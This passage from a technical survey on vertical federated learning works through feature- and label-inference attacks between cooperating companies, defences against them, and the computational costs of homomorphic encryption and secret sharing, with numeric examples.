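In the first worked example, the bank could recover the retailer's partial score of 1.2 from the prediction. If the bank also knows that the retailer's only weight is 0.4, it can divide 1.2 by 0.4 and learn that the customer made three purchases on credit.

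With two unknown features, one number is not enough. But a model with more classes returns more numbers, and Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, showed how to use them. They assume that the label party knows all the weights of the trained model, which it may need in order to explain its decisions, and sees the probability of every class. Adding the same amount to every class score $z_k$ leaves the probabilities $v_k$ unchanged, so the scores themselves stay hidden. Their differences do not:

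$$\ln v_k - \ln v_j = z_k - z_j .$$

A model with $c$ classes therefore gives $c-1$ independent differences, each a linear equation in the unknown features. In their example, a bank knows an applicant's age (25) and income (2,000), and a financial technology company knows the applicant's deposit and number of online purchases.

| | Weight on age | Weight on income | Weight on deposit | Weight on purchases | Probability |
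|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 | 0.867 |
| Class 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.084 |
| Class 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

The scores of classes 1 and 2 differ by $\ln(0.867/0.084) = 2.334$. Age and income account for 0.02 × 25 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = −0.1 of that, so the unknown features account for 2.434. The same steps for classes 2 and 3 leave −1.511. With deposit $d$ and purchases $s$, the bank has

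$$\begin{aligned} 0.0003\,d + 0.01\,s &= 2.434 \\ -0.0002\,d + 0.03\,s &= -1.511 \end{aligned}$$

and finds a deposit of about 8,012 and 3.05 purchases. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the difference comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimals.

The attacker can recover the unknown features exactly if there are at most $c-1$ of them and the equations are independent. On sensor data from electric drives, which has 11 classes, the attack recovered ten of the 48 features without error. When there are more unknowns, the attacker can take the smallest values that fit the equations, which was far better than random guessing on the drive data. A two-class lending model gives only one equation, so if a retailer contributes several features, the attacker cannot recover them exactly.

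### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree returns only a class, but the bank can use that class to rule out branches. In an example by Luo and colleagues, the applicant's age and income narrow five possible paths through the tree to two, and the predicted class narrows them to one. That path includes a test for a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns a range for the deposit.

Neural networks and random forests, which combine many trees, are too complex to solve this way. In Luo and colleagues' attack on these models, the bank trains a generator, a network that guesses the missing features from the bank's own features and some random numbers. The bank runs the joint model on the guesses, compares the result with the real prediction, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. For a forest, it first trains a neural network to imitate the forest. The attack needs no examples of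 the other party's data, but it needs the model and many predictions, perhaps a month's worth.

The attacks were tested on bank marketing, credit card, electric drive and news popularity data, with every feature scaled between 0 and 1. When the attacker lacked 40% of the features in the bank marketing data, the generator's mean squared error against a logistic regression was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because its scatter adds to the error, and always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.16 to 0.18. Without the bank's own features as input, the generator's error rose to 0.171, so its advantage came mainly from correlations between the two companies' data. A bank can therefore use income to estimate a deposit, but it learns much less about features unrelated to its own data.

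*Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) describes an attack that needs only one prediction. The attacker sets the unknown features to zero, runs the model, and adjusts them until the output matches the real prediction. The attack was tested on the bank marketing data, the drive data, readings from a robot's sensors, and satellite measurements of land. When the attacker lacked 90% of the features, its squared error on the drive and satellite data was between a third and a half of the equation-solving attack's.

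They also tested an attacker that does not know the retailer's weights but has complete data on a few customers, such as its own employees. The attacker trains a substitute for the retailer's model on these records and then attacks the substitute. For a logistic regression with $d$ unknown features, $d$ known customers are enough in principle. In the tests, a quarter of that number gave satisfactory results, or fewer than ten records for the bank marketing and robot data. For small neural networks, fewer than 25 records were enough on the satellite and drive data.

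Those networks had only eight neurons in each hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs as many known records as the number of unknown weights divided by the number of classes. Attacking a bottom model with 100,000 weights and ten classes would take about 10,000 known records, so hiding the weights protects a large model much better than a small one.

### Repeated scores during training

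In training, the label party receives a new embedding for each customer on every pass through the data. With a linear model and a single unknown feature, even one pass reveals the ratio between customers' values. For example, partial scores of 1.2 and 0.4 mean that the first customer made three times as many purchases on credit as the second, whatever the weight is.

Hu and Song showed that encryption does not always prevent this comparison. If the batches are small enough, the attacker can solve its own decrypted gradient for one value per record, as in the label attacks, and so learn the ratios within each batch. If the training data is reshuffled between passes, the attacker can also link ratios from different batches. With $m$ batches, $\lfloor \log_2 m \rfloor + 1$ passes reveal the ratios across the whole dataset, which is ten passes for 1,000 batches.

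A second unknown feature breaks the simple ratio, but changing weights give the attacker several scores per customer. Suppose the bank knows the retailer's data on two of its own employees, and the retailer's weights are (0.4, 0.1) in one round and (0.3, 0.2) in the next:

| | Purchases on credit | Returned items | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
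| Employee 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Customer | unknown | unknown | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In both rounds, the customer's score is the sum of the employees' scores, so the customer's features must be the sums of theirs, 4 purchases and 3 returns. The bank can work this out without knowing the weights. With $d$ unknown features, the attacker needs $d$ rounds with sufficiently different weights and $d$ known customers whose data are not linear combinations of one another.

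Features with two possible values are easier still to work out. If a retailer's two yes/no features have weights of 0.7 and 0.4, the only possible scores are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Customers with a score of 0 have neither feature, and those with 1.1 have both. Liu and colleagues list a published attack that recovers such features from embeddings when the bottom model has a single layer.

*A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) considers it impractical for a feature party to recover the label party's features, because the feature party receives only gradients. In logistic regression, however, if the feature party can read the residual, it can work out the label party's partial score, as in the earlier subtraction example. Each party can then use the calculation with known customers to work out the other's features.

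### Taking a batch gradient apart

In some vertical protocols, the parties upload gradients to a server that knows the model. Averaging gradients over a large batch usually helps to hide individual records, but here the server knows which records each batch contains. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses that knowledge to separate each record's contribution from the average.

One attack works out each record's contribution to a gradient by comparing sums over different batches. For example, if one gradient entry sums to 5 over records 1 and 2, to 6 over records 1 and 3, and to 7 over records 2 and 3, the three records must have contributed 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The attack does this for the first fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. It then solves for the inputs to that layer and searches for images that would produce them.

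The tests used 800 images in total from CIFAR-10, MNIST or Linnaeus 5, a set of photographs in five classes, and divided each image among four parties. The measure of quality was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where 30 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With 40 images per batch, the ratio was 31.8 decibels on CIFAR-10, 43.2 on MNIST and 33.2 on Linnaeus 5. Larger batches offered no protection, as the ratio on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.8 decibels with 10 images per batch to 38.9 with 100.

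Jin and colleagues prove that the first two steps succeed if the model stays fixed while the server collects its equations and the layer has more outputs than there are training records. Their layer had 1,024 outputs for 800 images. A company with 100,000 customers would rarely have a layer wide enough for the proof to apply. When the model kept learning during the attack, the peak signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.2 to 25.2 decibels as the learning rate rose tenfold.

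In their defence, each party uploads a fake gradient instead of the real one. The party picks the random gradient closest to the real one from a pool, then rearranges its entries so that the large and small ones sit where they do in the real gradient. This cut the ratio on CIFAR-10 from 28.7 to 7.7 decibels, while the training loss followed a similar curve. Training is guaranteed to converge if the fakes are close enough to the real gradients, but this guarantee does not limit what another attack could recover.

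### A label party that sends false gradients

A label party can do more damage by departing from the protocol, because the feature party updates its bottom model with whatever gradients it receives. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, designed an attack that turns the feature party's model into one the attacker can invert. The attacker needs a separate set of complete records, with all features and labels, from a similar population. In the main tests this set was a tenth the size of the training data. The attack has three steps:

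1. The attacker trains an encoder, which turns the other party's kind of features into embeddings, and a decoder, which turns embeddings back into features.
2. During joint training, it trains a third network to distinguish its encoder's embeddings from the feature party's, class by class. It then sends the feature party gradients that make the two kinds of embedding more alike.
3. Once they are similar, it runs its decoder on the feature party's embeddings.

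The tests split the features evenly between the two parties. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed features, so lower numbers mean a better attack. FSHA is an earlier attack that also sends false gradients, and SplitGuard is a method for detecting them.

| Data | Best semi-honest attack | FSHA | FSHA against SplitGuard | URVFL, with or without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
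| Credit records | 0.533 | 0.503 | 0.788 | 0.419 |
| Connected devices | 1.608 | 1.577 | 1.690 | 1.382 |
| MNIST | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.516 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.255 | 0.032 | 0.177 | 0.030 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.311 | 0.070 |

On CIFAR-10, URVFL is barely more accurate than FSHA, and its main advantage is that it escapes detection. Its results are weaker on tabular data than on images. Yao and colleagues scaled the tabular features to have a variance of 1, so guessing the average every time should score about 1. The attack beats that score on credit records but not on the device data.

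SplitGuard has the feature party occasionally submit batches with random labels and check whether the gradients change as they would in honest training. Another detector, Gradient Scrutinizer, compares gradients for records with the same label and with different labels. Both need label information that a feature party in vertical learning normally lacks, so a real retailer would be even less likely to notice the attack.

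A smaller set of known records may be enough to infer particular features. *HFIA* (2025) describes a label party that uses complete data on less than 1% of the records to infer sensitive features during training, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the scores

The simplest defence at prediction time is to round the probabilities. If the bank in the worked example received 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05, its equations would give 2.1 purchases and a deposit of about 8,218, which is still close to the true deposit. Rounding to one decimal turns at least one probability into zero, which has no logarithm. Luo and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal made the equation-solving attack worse than random guessing, while rounding to three decimals had little effect. Rounding barely affected the generator attack, because it learns from overall patterns.

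Returning only the predicted class protects more. Jiang and colleagues found that it clearly reduced the success of their attack without changing the model's accuracy, but a bank that sets interest rates by risk needs the probability itself. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each probability also gave a reasonable balance. None of these defences has been proven to work, and they have been tested only against particular attacks.

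The coordinator in *PRIVEE* keeps the probabilities in the same order when it alters them. It replaces each probability $c_j$ with

$$p_j = c_j(1+\sigma u_j) - \frac{2}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\sigma$ sets the amount of distortion. The random number $u_j$ comes from a slice of the range from 0 to 1 that depends on the class's rank, so a higher probability always gets a larger factor.

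Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, $\sigma$ is 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.7. The bank receives −0.512 and 2.488. It knows that the lower class's random number lies between 0 and 0.5, that the higher one's lies between 0.5 and 1, and that the probabilities sum to 1. From this it can work out that the smaller probability lies between 0.14 and 0.40, which is informative even though the exact value stays hidden.

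Since the order of the probabilities never changes, neither does the predicted class. The loss of accuracy was 0.00 on all five datasets, whereas noise calibrated for differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ cut accuracy on MNIST by about 64 percentage points. The paper proves that the order is preserved and that many different sets of probabilities are consistent with any single output. It also proves that if the bank requests the same prediction $T$ times, its expected error in estimating the probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/(T+1)$. The coordinator therefore has to limit repeated requests.

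The reported effect on feature reconstruction is harder to interpret. On MNIST, the mean squared error rose from 0.10 to 20.5 against the generator attack and reached 22.1 against the single-prediction attack. The single-prediction attack's code keeps its guesses between 0 and 1, so errors that large are impossible if the true pixels are on the same scale. The appendix describes the single-prediction figures as errors on the probabilities, in which case they do not measure how well the features are hidden. The paper also does not test a feature attack that first narrows the range of the probabilities, as in the example above.

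Changing the scores does not help if the label party receives embeddings directly. Luo and colleagues also suggest precautions before the collaboration starts, such as checking the number of classes against the number of features each party contributes and removing features that correlate strongly with the other party's. Removing these features reduces the leak at its source but may also remove information the model could use.

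### Compressing the embeddings

Sending a shorter embedding discards information that the attacker could use. If a retailer sends only $2a + b$ instead of two values $a$ and $b$, the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 5) both become 7. The label party cannot tell from the 7 alone which pair produced it, but it can guess the pair that is more common among customers.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed random matrix to shorten embeddings from 4,096 numbers to as few as 128 before sending them. It also trains the model to give records of the same class similar embeddings. The method made reconstruction up to seven times less effective while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy. The tests used split learning, where each client holds complete records and the server has no labels. In vertical learning, the label party has labels and features of its own to help it guess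 the other party's features.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that projection alone gives no formal guarantee. Known proofs for this kind of projection require added noise and only one release per record, but training releases a new projection of the same record on every pass.

Hashing compresses further, for example by keeping only the sign of each number in an embedding. A code of 64 signs can still take more than $10^{19}$ values, enough to give every customer a different one. If the label party knows or can imitate the bottom model, it can compute the code for every plausible combination of features and look for a match, just as an attacker can recover hashed phone numbers by hashing every possible number. Hashing therefore makes reconstruction harder but doesn't guarantee that it is impossible.

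The outcome also depends on whether the label party follows the protocol. Kang and colleagues concluded that existing protections can stop a semi-honest label party from inverting a bottom model. Yao and colleagues report that the URVFL attack reconstructed features well despite defences designed for both semi-honest and malicious attackers.

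## What does homomorphic encryption cost when features are split?

The attacks in the last two sections mostly begin with readable messages about individual customers. Homomorphic encryption can make those messages unreadable while still letting the parties compute with them. Horizontal systems use it too, but they need it to do much less.

*BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual horizontal arrangement between organisations. One client creates a key pair and shares it with the others. Each client encrypts its gradient, the server only adds the ciphertexts, which it cannot read, and every client decrypts the total. Everyone who has the key is entitled to the result.

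Even this is slow with Paillier encryption. In tests with nine clients and three models, encryption made each training step 96 to 154 times as long. Clients spent about 80% of their time encrypting and decrypting, and less than 0.5% computing gradients.

*FLASHE* (2021) describes a lighter scheme that raised training time by at most 6%. It is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts, which suits clients who share a key and hide their updates from a server. In vertical training, the retailer has to combine the bank's encrypted numbers with its own without being able to read them, so it can't share the bank's key.

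Vertical logistic regression needs more than addition. The parties have to multiply encrypted residuals by features, find a substitute for the nonlinear function $\sigma$, and decide who may decrypt the results.

### Logistic regression with a coordinator

Hardy and colleagues worked out a solution in 2017 for two companies and a coordinator, which creates the keys and is the only one that can decrypt. Paillier encryption cannot compute $\sigma$, so they replaced the error with the first terms of its Taylor series around zero. For a customer with label 1 and score $z$, this gives

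$$\ln(1+e^{-z}) \approx \ln 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8} .$$

The derivative is now a straight line, and for either label $y$ the residual becomes

$$p - y \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{4} - y ,$$

which needs only additions and multiplication by a known number. The approximation is good near zero and poor elsewhere. For a customer with label 1:

| Score | Exact residual | Approximate residual |
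|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.378 | −0.375 |
| 2 | −0.119 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.018 | 0.5 |

At a score of 4, the model's prediction is confident and correct, but the approximate residual has the wrong sign and pushes the score back down. Hardy and colleagues therefore rescale the features so that most scores stay small. They rejected longer series because the fourth-order version can take negative values, so it is unsuitable for minimising, and the sixth-order version requires too much computation under encryption. On nine datasets, the approximation changed accuracy and AUC by at most 1.8 percentage points.

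The two customers from the earlier logistic regression example show how a training step works. They made 2 and 5 purchases on credit, have savings of 4 and 45 thousand, and have labels 1 and 0.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's part: a quarter of its partial score, plus ½, minus the label | −0.55 | −0.0625 |
| Retailer's part: a quarter of its partial score | 0.175 | 0.4375 |
| Residual | −0.375 | 0.375 |

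1. The bank sends its parts, −0.55 and −0.0625, to the retailer in encrypted form.
2. The retailer adds its own parts and gets the encrypted residuals.
3. The retailer multiplies the encrypted residuals by 2 and 5 and adds the results to get an encrypted 1.125, its gradient. It also sends the encrypted residuals back to the bank, which uses its savings column to get an encrypted 15.375.
4. The coordinator decrypts both gradients, updates all the weights and sends the new model to both companies.

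The exact gradients are 1.13 and 15.48, so the approximation makes little difference here.

The protocol also hides which customers the companies share. The coordinator matches the records and gives both companies an encrypted 1 for each matched row and an encrypted 0 for each unmatched row. The companies multiply their parts by these encrypted flags, so unmatched rows add nothing to the gradient. This protection fails in a batch with only one match, because the gradient then reveals that customer's label.

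Paillier encryption handles only whole numbers, so Hardy and colleagues write each decimal as a whole number and an exponent, and encrypt only the whole number. The exponent is left unencrypted, which reveals roughly how large each value is. They suggest using the same exponent for every value to stop this leak.

One pass over $n$ records in batches of $s$, with $d$ features, takes up to

$$2n + 2\left\lceil \frac{n}{s} \right\rceil d$$

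ciphertexts. With a million records, 100 features and batches of 100, that is 4 million ciphertexts, or about 1 GB at 256 bytes each. A horizontal client that trains the same 100 weights and uploads them once per pass sends 100 ciphertexts, or about 26 KB.

### What the coordinator sees

In this design, the coordinator and both companies see every gradient and the complete model. Hardy and colleagues do not count model updates as private, but a bank that knows the retailer's weights can use them to work backwards from predictions to the retailer's features.

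The masked protocol by Yang and colleagues solves both problems because the coordinator sees only masked gradients and each company keeps its own weights. Yang and colleagues suggest a government authority or a secure processor could act as coordinator.

Each company still sees its own gradient after removing the mask, and Liu, Zou and colleagues showed that this gradient can be enough to recover the labels in a small batch.

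### Giving the label party the key

Many companies cannot find a coordinator that both sides trust. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator*, removed the role in a system for the Chinese internet company Baidu. The bank holds the key, and a training step works as follows:

1. The retailer sends its partial scores, 0.7 and 1.75, to the bank without encryption.
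2. The bank adds its own partial scores, computes the exact probabilities, and sends the retailer the encrypted residuals.
3. The retailer multiplies the residuals by its features, adds them up, adds an encrypted random mask, and sends the result to the bank.
4. The bank decrypts the masked gradient and returns it, and the retailer removes the mask.

This takes four messages instead of the six in the protocol with a coordinator. It also needs no approximation of $\sigma$, because the bank applies the function to readable scores. However, the bank sees the retailer's partial score for every customer.

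Yang, Ren and colleagues estimate when these scores give away the retailer's data. With $n$ customers and $m$ retailer features, each round gives the bank $n$ equations and adds $m$ unknown weights, so the equations match or outnumber the unknowns once the number of rounds $r$ satisfies

$$r \ge \frac{nm}{n-m} .$$

With 10,000 customers and 10 features, this takes roughly eleven rounds, far fewer than most training runs use. But doubling every feature value and halving every weight would produce the same scores, so the bank also needs some outside information, such as complete records for a few customers.

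The random mask also keeps the bank from calculating the retailer's features. The bank knows the residuals, so if it could read the retailer's gradient, it would get one equation per feature each round. After as many rounds as there are customers, it could solve for all the features.

Yang, Ren and colleagues consider the protocol secure in practice if the parties check conditions like these. Other designs combine encryption with secret sharing to hide the partial scores without a coordinator.

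### Decision trees need only sums

Tree models suit additive encryption better than logistic regression does. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *SecureBoost*, adapted XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. To choose a split, XGBoost needs two numbers per customer, the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the score. For a two-class task, these are

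$$g_i = p_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i) .$$

A candidate split sends some customers to the left and the rest to the right. Let $G_L$ and $H_L$ be the sums of $g$ and $h$ on the left, and $G_R$ and $H_R$ the sums on the right. XGBoost rates any group of customers by $S(G,H) = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, and the gain from the split compares the two new groups with the undivided one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(G_L,H_L) + S(G_R,H_R) - S(G_L+G_R,\,H_L+H_R)\big] - \gamma ,$$

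where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are settings that keep the trees simple. The formula needs only sums from the retailer, so the bank can send it encrypted derivatives, decrypt the sums that come back, and do the nonlinear part itself.

Suppose four customers made 1, 2, 3 and 6 purchases on credit, and the last two missed a payment. The model starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5, so $g$ is 0.5 for the customers who paid and −0.5 for those who did not, and $h$ is 0.25 for all four. The bank encrypts these eight numbers and sends them to the retailer. The retailer adds up the ciphertexts for the customers below each possible threshold and returns the encrypted sums. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the bank gets:

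| Candidate split | $G_L$ | $H_L$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 purchase | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| At most 2 purchases | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| At most 3 purchases | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The bank sees only numbered candidate splits, not descriptions such as "at most 2 purchases". It tells the retailer that it chose candidate 2. The retailer stores the threshold in a private lookup table and tells the bank which customers go left. To make a prediction for a new customer, the bank follows the tree and asks the retailer which way to go at each of the retailer's splits.

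The parties add exact derivatives, so they build the same tree that XGBoost would build on the pooled data. The method also needs no coordinator.

### What each side learns from a tree

The bank learns a good deal about the retailer's features. After the split above, it knows that customers 1 and 2 have lower values than customers 3 and 4 on one of the retailer's features. Each further split on the same feature refines the ranking.

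The bank can also work out customer counts from the sums. In the first tree every $h$ is 0.25, so an $H_L$ of 0.75 means that three customers fall below the third threshold, and a $G_L$ of 0.5 means that two of them paid and one did not. The bank gets such counts for every candidate split, including those it rejects.

Cheng and colleagues say that secure multiparty computation could hide the rejected sums but would slow training significantly. They consider it hard to hide which customers go left or right without making predictions much slower.

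The retailer learns something about the labels. As *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2023) describes the protocol, the bank sends each node's set of customers along with the encrypted derivatives, so the retailer can see which customers end up together. Customers in the same leaf often have the same label. If the retailer also knows a first-tree leaf's weight $w$, the number that the leaf adds to a customer's score, it can estimate the share of customers in that leaf with label 1. In a large leaf, with a starting probability of $a$, that share is approximately

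$$\theta = a + a(1-a)\,w .$$

With $a = 0.5$, a weight of 1.2 means that about 80% of the customers in the leaf missed a payment.

To reduce this leak, Cheng and colleagues have the bank build the first tree alone, from its own features, and keep the leaf weights of all trees to itself. The retailer sees only later trees, which group customers by the errors left by earlier trees. From the first tree to the second, the average share of the majority label in a leaf fell from 0.81 to 0.67 on one credit dataset and from 0.72 to 0.64 on another. The change lowered the model's AUC by 0.004 on one dataset and 0.002 on the other.

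The leaf figures may not reflect how well the retailer could guess in practice. On the second dataset, predicting that everyone would pay was right 78% of the time, so any grouping of those customers has an average majority share of at least 0.78. The reported shares probably come from a sample with a more even mix of labels, in which case the retailer would face a different mix in practice.

### Packing values into one ciphertext

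A Paillier ciphertext is the same length whether it encrypts a small number or a large one. A 2,048-bit key can encrypt a number about 2,048 bits long, but a gradient value takes only 32 bits, so encrypting values one at a time wastes most of the space. Zhang and colleagues designed BatchCrypt to use that space. A client rounds its gradient values to short whole numbers, joins many of them into one long number, and encrypts it. When the server adds two such ciphertexts, each value is added to the one in the same position. Spare "guard" bits between the values keep any carry from spilling into the next value.

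In horizontal training with nine clients, BatchCrypt made three models train 23 to 93 times as fast and cut communication by a factor of 66 to 101. Accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Batch Homomorphic Encryption for Vertically Federated XGBoost*, found that the method breaks in SecureBoost because it uses two's complement, which represents a negative number by subtracting its size from a power of two. In eight bits, −1 becomes 256 − 1 = 255 and −6 becomes 250. The sum is 505, or 256 + 249. The 249 correctly represents −7, but the extra 256 carries into the guard bits, even though −7 fits in eight bits.

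Each further negative number adds another carry. Two guard bits can hold at most three carries, so adding four small negative numbers fills them, which the system treats as an overflow error. A fifth would carry into the neighbouring value.

Xu and colleagues say that such errors are rare in horizontal training, where the server adds only a few values in each position (nine in BatchCrypt's tests). In vertical XGBoost, the retailer adds thousands of derivatives for each candidate split. A node with 1,000 customers who missed a payment would produce about 1,000 carries.

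The fix makes every number non-negative before encryption. To add −1 and −6, the bank first adds 6 to each to get 5 and 0. The retailer's encrypted sum is 5, and after decryption the bank subtracts 2 × 6 to get −7. The bank has to know how many customers' values the retailer added to subtract the right amount. In the experiments, the bank shifted every derivative by 10, capped the result at 20, and then rounded it to a whole number on a scale that left room for the sum over all customers.

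The repaired method packs each customer's $g$ and $h$ into one ciphertext. On two credit datasets, it cut total running time by 25% to 45%, in the best case from 85 minutes to 48. Test AUC changed by at most 0.0015.

The saving is much smaller than BatchCrypt's because the vertical method packs only two numbers at a time. In horizontal training, all the values in a packed ciphertext go through the same additions, so a client can pack values for many weights together. In SecureBoost, the retailer sends some customers left and others right, so the bank cannot simply pack two customers' values together. With 30-bit values and two guard bits each, a packed pair takes 64 bits, a small part of the space available with a 1,024-bit key.

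### Running times and key sizes

For vertical linear models, computing on encrypted data takes longer than encrypting it. Cai, Fan and colleagues timed FATE on 5,000 records with 2,000 features split among four parties. Without network delays, arithmetic on ciphertexts took the most time, followed by encryption. Each party encrypts one number per record, or 20,000 in total, but the parties multiply each record's encrypted residual by each of that record's 2,000 feature values, which takes 10 million multiplications per pass. Compressing the features into fewer columns before training cut this overhead by 22% to 41%. When some parties had slow connections, communication took the most time.

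Encryption time depends heavily on the machine. Xu and colleagues took about 100 seconds to encrypt 10,000 whole numbers with a 1,024-bit key on a laptop, and each ciphertext was about 30 times as long as the original number. Zhang and colleagues encrypted 900,000 decimals with the same key length on a cloud server in 217 seconds, about 40 times as fast. SecureBoost encrypts two numbers per customer for each tree, so encryption for a tree with 91,500 customers would take half an hour at the laptop's speed and 44 seconds at the server's.

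Dedicated hardware could help further. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *FLASH*, designed an accelerator for federated learning between organisations and calculated that a custom chip would be 23.6 times as fast as their prototype on reprogrammable hardware.

Longer keys cost much more. These are the cloud server's figures for the 900,000 decimals, which take up 6.9 MB unencrypted:

| Key length in bits | Size after encryption | Encryption | Decryption |
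|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 288 MB | 217 s | 69 s |
| 2,048 | 527 MB | 1,153 s | 357 s |
| 3,072 | 755 MB | 3,111 s | 994 s |

Zhang and colleagues describe this growth as linear. That is roughly true of the size, but doubling the key length multiplied the encryption time by 5.3.

The key length matters because anyone who factors the public key $N$ can decrypt every message encrypted with it. RSA, an older encryption scheme, also relies on factoring being hard, and researchers had factored an 829-bit RSA number by 2020. The US standards agency NIST disallowed new RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013.

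Several of the timings above therefore come from keys that are too short to rely on. Hardy and colleagues used a 1,024-bit key, and Xu and colleagues tested keys of 128 to 1,024 bits. Cheng and colleagues used 512 bits, a size that researchers first factored in 1999. In SecureBoost, a retailer that factored the bank's key could read every customer's derivatives and use them to work out the labels, even years later from stored messages. Zhang and colleagues gave 2,048 bits as the minimum secure length as of 2019, and encryption at that length should take about five times as long as in a 1,024-bit benchmark.

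Lattice-based schemes do not depend on factoring, and their way of packing numbers suits the vertical case better. One ciphertext holds thousands of numbers, and multiplying it by a list of unencrypted numbers multiplies each pair separately. The bank could send the residuals −0.378 and 0.378 in one ciphertext, and the retailer could multiply them by 2 and 5 to get −0.756 and 1.89, still encrypted. To add these two values, the retailer has to add the ciphertext to a copy of itself with the positions shifted. Shifting is much slower than adding in these schemes, so it offsets some of the time that packing saves.

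## What does secret sharing have to compute when features are split?

Homomorphic encryption lets a company multiply an encrypted number by one it can read. Some vertical protocols hide the weights as well as the data, so the company can read neither factor, and decision trees need comparisons between hidden numbers. Secret sharing can multiply and compare hidden numbers, but the companies have to exchange messages throughout the computation.

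The sum in horizontal federated learning needs only additions, which the servers can do on their shares without exchanging messages. Vertical training has to multiply features by weights, apply $\sigma$, and multiply the residuals by the features.

### One multiplication

Suppose the retailer and the bank hold shares of a customer's feature value (3) and residual (2), and want shares of the product (6). They work modulo 11. The retailer's shares are 8 and 10, and the bank's are 6 and 3. If each party multiplied its own two shares, the products would sum to 80 + 18 = 98, which is 10 modulo 11 instead of 6. The missing terms, 8 × 3 and 6 × 10, each combine one party's share with the other's.

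Donald Beaver's 1991 method solves this problem with a triple prepared in advance, made up of two random numbers $u$ and $v$ and their product. In this example the triple is 4, 5 and 9, because $4 \times 5 = 20$, which is 9 modulo 11. Each party holds a share of each number, but neither knows the numbers.

| | Retailer's share | Bank's share | Sum, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $x$ | 8 | 6 | 3 |
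| Residual $r$ | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Random $u$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Random $v$ | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Product $uv$ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference $x-u$ | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Difference $r-v$ | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Product $xr$ | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The parties exchange their shares of the two differences, so both learn 10 and 8. They then use the identity

$$xr = uv + (r-v)\,u + (x-u)\,v + (x-u)(r-v) .$$

Each party can compute on its own its share of the first three terms, and the retailer adds the last term, 10 × 8. The total is 9 + 32 + 50 + 80 = 171, which is 6 modulo 11.

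The parties learn nothing about the feature from the opened value 10, because each of the eleven possible features matches exactly one value of $u$. They must not reuse $u$ for another customer. If that customer's feature were 5, they would open 5 − 4 = 1 and could subtract 10 to get 2 modulo 11, the difference between the two customers' features.

Each party therefore sends two numbers per multiplication, or 16 bytes with 64-bit arithmetic. Both parties can send at the same time, so each multiplication takes one round of messages.

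A regression step on 128 customers with 784 features multiplies every feature value by a weight and then by a residual, about 200,000 multiplications in all. With a separate triple for each multiplication, each party would send about 400,000 numbers. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) reduces this by preparing triples for whole tables. The parties mask the dataset once, which is safe because the same random number always hides the same feature value. For 60,000 records, each party sends 47 million numbers, or about 376 MB, to do this. In each later step, the parties mask only the weights and residuals, so each sends 784 + 128 = 912 numbers.

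Tables reduce the traffic, but the steps still have to happen in order. The parties need the scores before they can compute the residuals, and the residuals before the gradient, so every training step takes several rounds of communication. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, two rounds per step add 80 seconds over 1,000 steps, however much bandwidth the connection has. *Adam in Private* (2021) reports that FALCON, a three-server system, took 13 minutes to train a small neural network on handwritten digits over a local network and almost four and a half hours over a wide-area one.

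### Comparisons, decimals and the preparation of triples

Neither party can tell from its own share whether a hidden number is positive. Suppose the two shares add up to the hidden number modulo 100, with 50 to 99 representing negative numbers. If one party's share is 62, the hidden number is 7 if the other share is 45, but −13 (represented by 87) if the other share is 25. To compare two hidden numbers, the parties subtract one from the other and find the sign of the result, which requires working with its individual bits.

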